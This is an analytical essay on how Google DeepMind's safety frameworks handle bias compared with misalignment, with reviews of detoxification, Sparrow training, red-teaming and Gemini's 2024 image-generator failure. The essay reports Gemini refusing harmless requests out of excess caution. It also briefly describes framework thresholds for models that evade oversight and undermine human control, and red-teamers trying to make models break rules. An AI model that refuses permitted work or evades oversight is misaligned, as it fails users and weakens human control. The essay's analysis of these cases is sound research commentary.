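Google DeepMind's technical safety documents set their scope by the size of the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) addresses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and covers only risks that could "significantly harm humanity". It divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two.

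The paper's defences against misalignment suggest that it uses the term narrowly. One is to train the model well and help people supervise it. The other is to monitor the model and restrict its access, to limit the damage "even if the model is misaligned". These measures suit a system that might act against the people in charge of it. Such monitoring would find nothing wrong with a CV assistant that did what a prejudiced employer wanted, unless somebody also told the monitors to compare its scores for men and women. Discrimination on a very large scale might count as a mistake or a structural risk, but the paper gives those two categories less attention.

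Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns concern about severe harm into a procedure. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, covers four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine-learning research and misalignment

For each domain, the company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without precautions. If a model reaches one, the company can make it generally available only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

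The framework ties misalignment to human control. Its lowest misalignment threshold concerns models that can understand their situation and evade oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". The document does not mention bias or discrimination, and it leaves risks outside its scope to Google's other responsibility and safety practices.

Severity only partly explains the omission. The new version adds a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, yet the company applies it only to weapons of mass destruction and to machine-learning research and misalignment. The larger reason is that the framework measures what a model is able to do. Discrimination requires very little ability, as Amazon's tool showed years ago, and a model does not need to reach a new level of competence to start discriminating. A procedure for finding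 dangerous capabilities would miss bias even if the company regarded it as severe.

Therefore, under the framework, a biased model that reaches none of the thresholds poses "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment", though the same model may be unsafe to deploy by the standard of the 2021 report. These judgments do not strictly conflict, because the framework covers only certain risks and allows for stricter measures on other grounds. But the framework ties a rule about releases to its judgment and has no such rule for discrimination.

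Misalignment, meanwhile, has gained a firmer place in the company's procedures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Five months later, misalignment was part of a full domain. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind writes that these protocols keep its most advanced models "aligned with human values". Gabriel uses almost the same phrase, but he asks whose values these should be and what process should decide, and the framework does not address either question.

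Google Cloud's customer guide, *Safety (Responsible AI)*, uses "alignment" in yet another sense. It defines "alignment risks" as the chance that generated content will be irrelevant or inaccurate. By that definition, an answer that demeans a religious group could be well aligned if it was relevant and free of factual errors.

### Content policies, model cards and releases

Bias might instead come under Google's rules on content. Google's (2026) report on responsible AI describes content safety policies separately from its frameworks for the "more nascent risks" of frontier models. It names child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas for these protections. Bias is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so Google may still have a policy on it. Even if content rules do cover bias, a reviewer who checks answers one by one can catch a slur but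 would miss a tendency to score women slightly lower.

Model cards, the short documents that accompany each release, are another place where a company could report such a tendency. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says these cards provide essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. The July 2026 card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and occasional slowness and timeouts under known limitations. It also mentions continuing work against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It does not list bias there, though it refers readers to an earlier card for more. The company's *Model cards* index includes several later cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, so a single card is weak evidence about current practice.

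Documents like these are good evidence of how a company sorts risks, but not of whether the sorting is right. The published text would look the same whether a company kept bias out of its severe-risk framework because it has a strong team working on bias elsewhere or because nobody has made it a condition of release.

Published procedures also don't prove that a company follows them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. According to Fortune, an expert on AI governance criticised the card as meagre when it appeared, and Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family.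 Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, worried that this could leave out versions adapted for particular jobs, which may behave very differently from the original. For example, a report on the original model could miss any bias introduced by adapting it to screen CVs.

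## What experiments and a deployed system show

Companies make language models safer by filtering out toxic text and training them on human judgements. In experiments DeepMind published in 2021 and 2022, both methods reduced offensive output or rule-breaking, but some kinds of bias got worse.

### What the tests measure

In their 2023 review of safety tests, Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping. Sixty covered only text. Fourteen of the 83, or 17%, dealt with binary gender and occupation, for example whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. The researchers found gaps in coverage of disability, age, religion, nationality and social class. They counted only tests that had already been applied to a generative system and that they or their reviewers knew of by October 2023, so they may have missed some.

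The gender-and-occupation tests may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three such tests with three realistic writing tasks on seven models. In one standard test, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients" and must identify who "he" is. The researchers then change "he" to "she" and check whether the model does worse. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model in the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely unrelated to one another, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write skewed user profiles.

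Researchers have since extended the tests to other languages and groups. *PBBQ* (2025) is a bias benchmark in Persian, and *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examines how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo represents caste and religion in India. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. They found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, while outside evaluators covered bias more widely and more rigorously.

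### Who judges the output

Two Google DeepMind studies tested whether judgments of a model depend on who makes them. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Automatically generated instructions specified which rule each person should try to make the model break and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, which race or gender to target. Other participants, only some of whom belonged to the targeted group, then judged whether the model had broken the rule.

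Members of the targeted group found a violation in 45% of these conversations. The figure for outsiders is unclear, because the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The table also lists 41% for each of the two rules, and a combined rate should lie between the separate ones. The 30% is therefore probably a mistake, and the true gap is probably only a few percentage points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

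The study also found that the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men. Tests of race or gender alone would have missed this bias, because the model was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another. The researchers tested one model, in English, and only for race and gender.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did something similar for images in *Whose View of Safety?*. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate how harmful they found 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. They compared these ratings with those of trained policy raters and two automatic safety filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma.

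The policy raters and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 pairs chosen to represent bias (68%), but only 38% of the sexually explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. The standard checks missed many more cases of bias than of explicit imagery when measured against the diverse group's ratings. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters were each likely to flag between 24 and 28 bias pairs that everyone else would pass.

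The researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary images. The differences between groups were modest. If a Black rater and a white rater scored the same kind of image for harm to themselves, the Black rater had a 57% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. A disagreement between the diverse raters and the policy raters does not by itself show who is right. The study does show that the amount of bias a company finds can depend on which raters it uses.

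### Filtering toxic language

Filters can also create bias in the model itself. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making a DeepMind language model less toxic. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, using scores from Perspective API, a tool developed for online comments. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents. The second had the trained model write up to four continuations of a text and returned the first one a separate classifier scored as safe, or the least toxic one if none passed. The third steered the model's internal calculations away from toxic text as it wrote.

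The researchers gave each model the start of a text and had it write 25 continuations. The table shows how often at least one continuation scored as toxic.

| Method | After a toxic opening | After a non-toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filtering of output | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored as very toxic were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the flagged continuations from the model with the strictest training filter.

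The same kind of mistake affects the training data. If the scoring tool wrongly treats a harmless text about gay people as toxic, the filter removes it and the model has less such text to learn from. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect with the model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised the loss more for the sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

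The same pattern appeared with dialect. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. The difference of 0.76 means that the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text was, on (geometric) average, less than half as high in African-American English as in white-aligned English (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47). Filtering widened this gap. Welbl and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), an independent study that tested detoxified models on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities or used African-American English.

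However, a small change in loss can hide a large bias. Suppose a filter on the model's output blocks 99 of every 100 texts about women and lets everything else through. The probability that the system produces any given text about women falls by at most a factor of 100, which adds at most ln 100, or about 4.6, to the total loss for that text. For a text of 100 word-pieces, that is less than 0.05 per word-piece. The loss would barely change even though the filter had removed almost all texts about women. Welbl and colleagues prove the general result and warn that a small gap in loss does not establish that bias is low.

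The experiments used one small English-language model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers think less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. Higher loss is also a likely cause of harm rather than harm itself. Still, the filters lowered a toxicity score, as their designers intended, and the model got worse at representing some of the people whom toxic language most often targets.

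### Rules and human feedback in Sparrow

Filtering is a crude method. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct one, used to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could look up answers with Google Search. Gabriel, Weidinger, Isaac and Irving worked on the project.

The team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on stereotypes. Human raters read conversations and chose the best of several possible replies to each. They also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and recorded whether they had succeeded. The team trained separate models to predict which replies raters would prefer and whether a rule had been broken, and used reinforcement learning to adjust Sparrow towards replies that people would prefer and that would follow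 the rules.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations, much less often than versions without this training. But the training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. They had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare raters distressing material. Sparrow could also find web pages, including forums, that supported a stereotype. And many of the people choosing the best replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke them.

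More data might fix those problems, but not necessarily distributional bias, which shows up only across many outputs. Sparrow's answers could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists.

The team therefore tested for bias separately. On their scale, 1 means a model always gives the stereotyped answer, −1 means it always gives the opposite answer, and 0 means an even balance. On Winogender, a test about pronouns and occupations, the score rose from 0.06 before the training to 0.10 after. On another set of pronoun questions, the model was about 36 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype, both before and after the training.

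The clearest change was on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "I don't know". On those questions, the average bias score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for disability, age and physical appearance.

Much of this increase seems to have come from Sparrow's greater willingness to answer. The score for these questions is lower when a model declines to answer more often. Suppose a model picks the stereotyped answer in three out of four guesses, which is a score of 0.5 on the guesses alone. Its overall score is 0.05 if it guesses on 10% of the questions and 0.10 if it guesses on 20%, though its guesses are equally prejudiced in both cases. People who choose the best reply may well prefer a definite answer to "I don't know",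 which would explain why the training had this effect, but the team did not test this.

Training therefore improved Sparrow on the alignment measures it targeted, but made it more biased on tests that were not part of training. The bias scores are small and come from the kind of test that Lum and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to realistic use. Even so, they count against the hope that better rule-following will also remove bias. Developers who want less distributional bias have to measure it across many outputs and train against it.

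The result leaves open whether bias is a form of misalignment. Under the narrow definition of alignment, one could say that the training improved alignment and that fairness is a separate subject. Under Gabriel's wider definition, the training improved alignment with some values and worsened it with another. Glaese and colleagues present the bias tests as part of their work on alignment, and warn that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones.

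More recent evidence suggests the same, though much of it is second-hand. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of existing research, reports that gaps across gender, race and age remained wide after training on human feedback. It also cites a comparison of models ranging from Word2Vec, an early word-representation system, to GPT-4. In that comparison, bias fell as models grew and rose again after developers trained them to follow instructions.

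### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

Sparrow's developers wrote its rules themselves, with advice from legal and other experts. Gabriel had argued that such principles should come from a fair process, and one of his candidates was Rawls's veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested it with 2,508 people in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023).

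Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. Some fields had many trees and others few, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had good fields, or it could help those who were worst off. In half the conditions, participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had. In the rest, they knew their field first. The other three members of the group were computer programs, though only participants in the fourth study were told this.

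In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. In the second study, which had 890 participants and a plan registered in advance, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen it, about 72% of those behind the veil would have done so. The multiplier was 9.3 in the much smaller first study, 2.2 in a version played as a real-time video game, and 4.5 when participants knew that the others were programs.

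To check whether people stood by their choice, the researchers gave each participant a new field after the game and asked which principle they would want next time. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field and would earn more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice predicted that choice far better than attitude to risk did. This is evidence against the view that people behind the veil are merely insuring themselves against bad luck.

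The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. They take this to mean that people need a description in words to reason morally about a principle. Part of the effect may also have come from the wording, since the phrase "most disadvantaged" evokes sympathy.

These experiments support part of Gabriel's proposal by showing that ordinary people can use the procedure, that it makes them less self-interested, and that many accept the result afterwards. But all the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and they could choose between only two principles, both selected by the researchers. Mohamed and colleagues' question about who gets to write the principles therefore applies to these experiments too.

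The game also provides little evidence about discrimination. Participants were badly off because of a random draw, whereas the prisoners and job applicants in disputes about bias may be badly off because of how institutions have treated their group. An assistant that helped the worst off could still favour men among people with equally poor fields. Researchers could ask people who don't know which group they belong to what error rates they would accept in parole tools, but these studies did not.

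### Gemini's image generator

Choosing between principles became a practical problem for Google in February 2024. The company had added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, using a model called Imagen 2. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were outraged by its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

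Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range, and the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted the system to refuse to show any group or to produce false historical images.

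On this account, the failure was technical. Google knew that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, but the system didn't, which would count as misalignment even on the narrow definition. The problem was also roughly the reverse of Sparrow's, where training corrected individual replies but left a bias across many of them. Google tried to correct the balance across many images and produced individual images that were false.

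Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant but imperfect attempt to show variety. If the first group is right, the system was partly aligned with its developer's values, and the critics objected to those values. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024) that some responses had "shown bias", and he called this "completely unacceptable".

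The technical explanation works well for the pictures of soldiers and Vikings, because Google disowned them and they can be judged against history. It is less complete for ordinary requests. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a country are women. An image generator could draw women 80% of the time, to match the workforce, or half the time, to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. For ethnicity, it could match the population of the user's country or of the whole world. Each choice is defensible, and making the software more accurate would not resolve which one to choose. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by hedging, but a picture of a nurse has to show a particular person.

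Raghavan's post is Google's own defence, and it gives no test results or details of the tuning, so outsiders cannot use it to check how much of the failure was accidental. He promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Testers can compare a picture of a German soldier from 1943 with the historical record, but before they can test pictures of football players, somebody has to decide what range of people the system should show.
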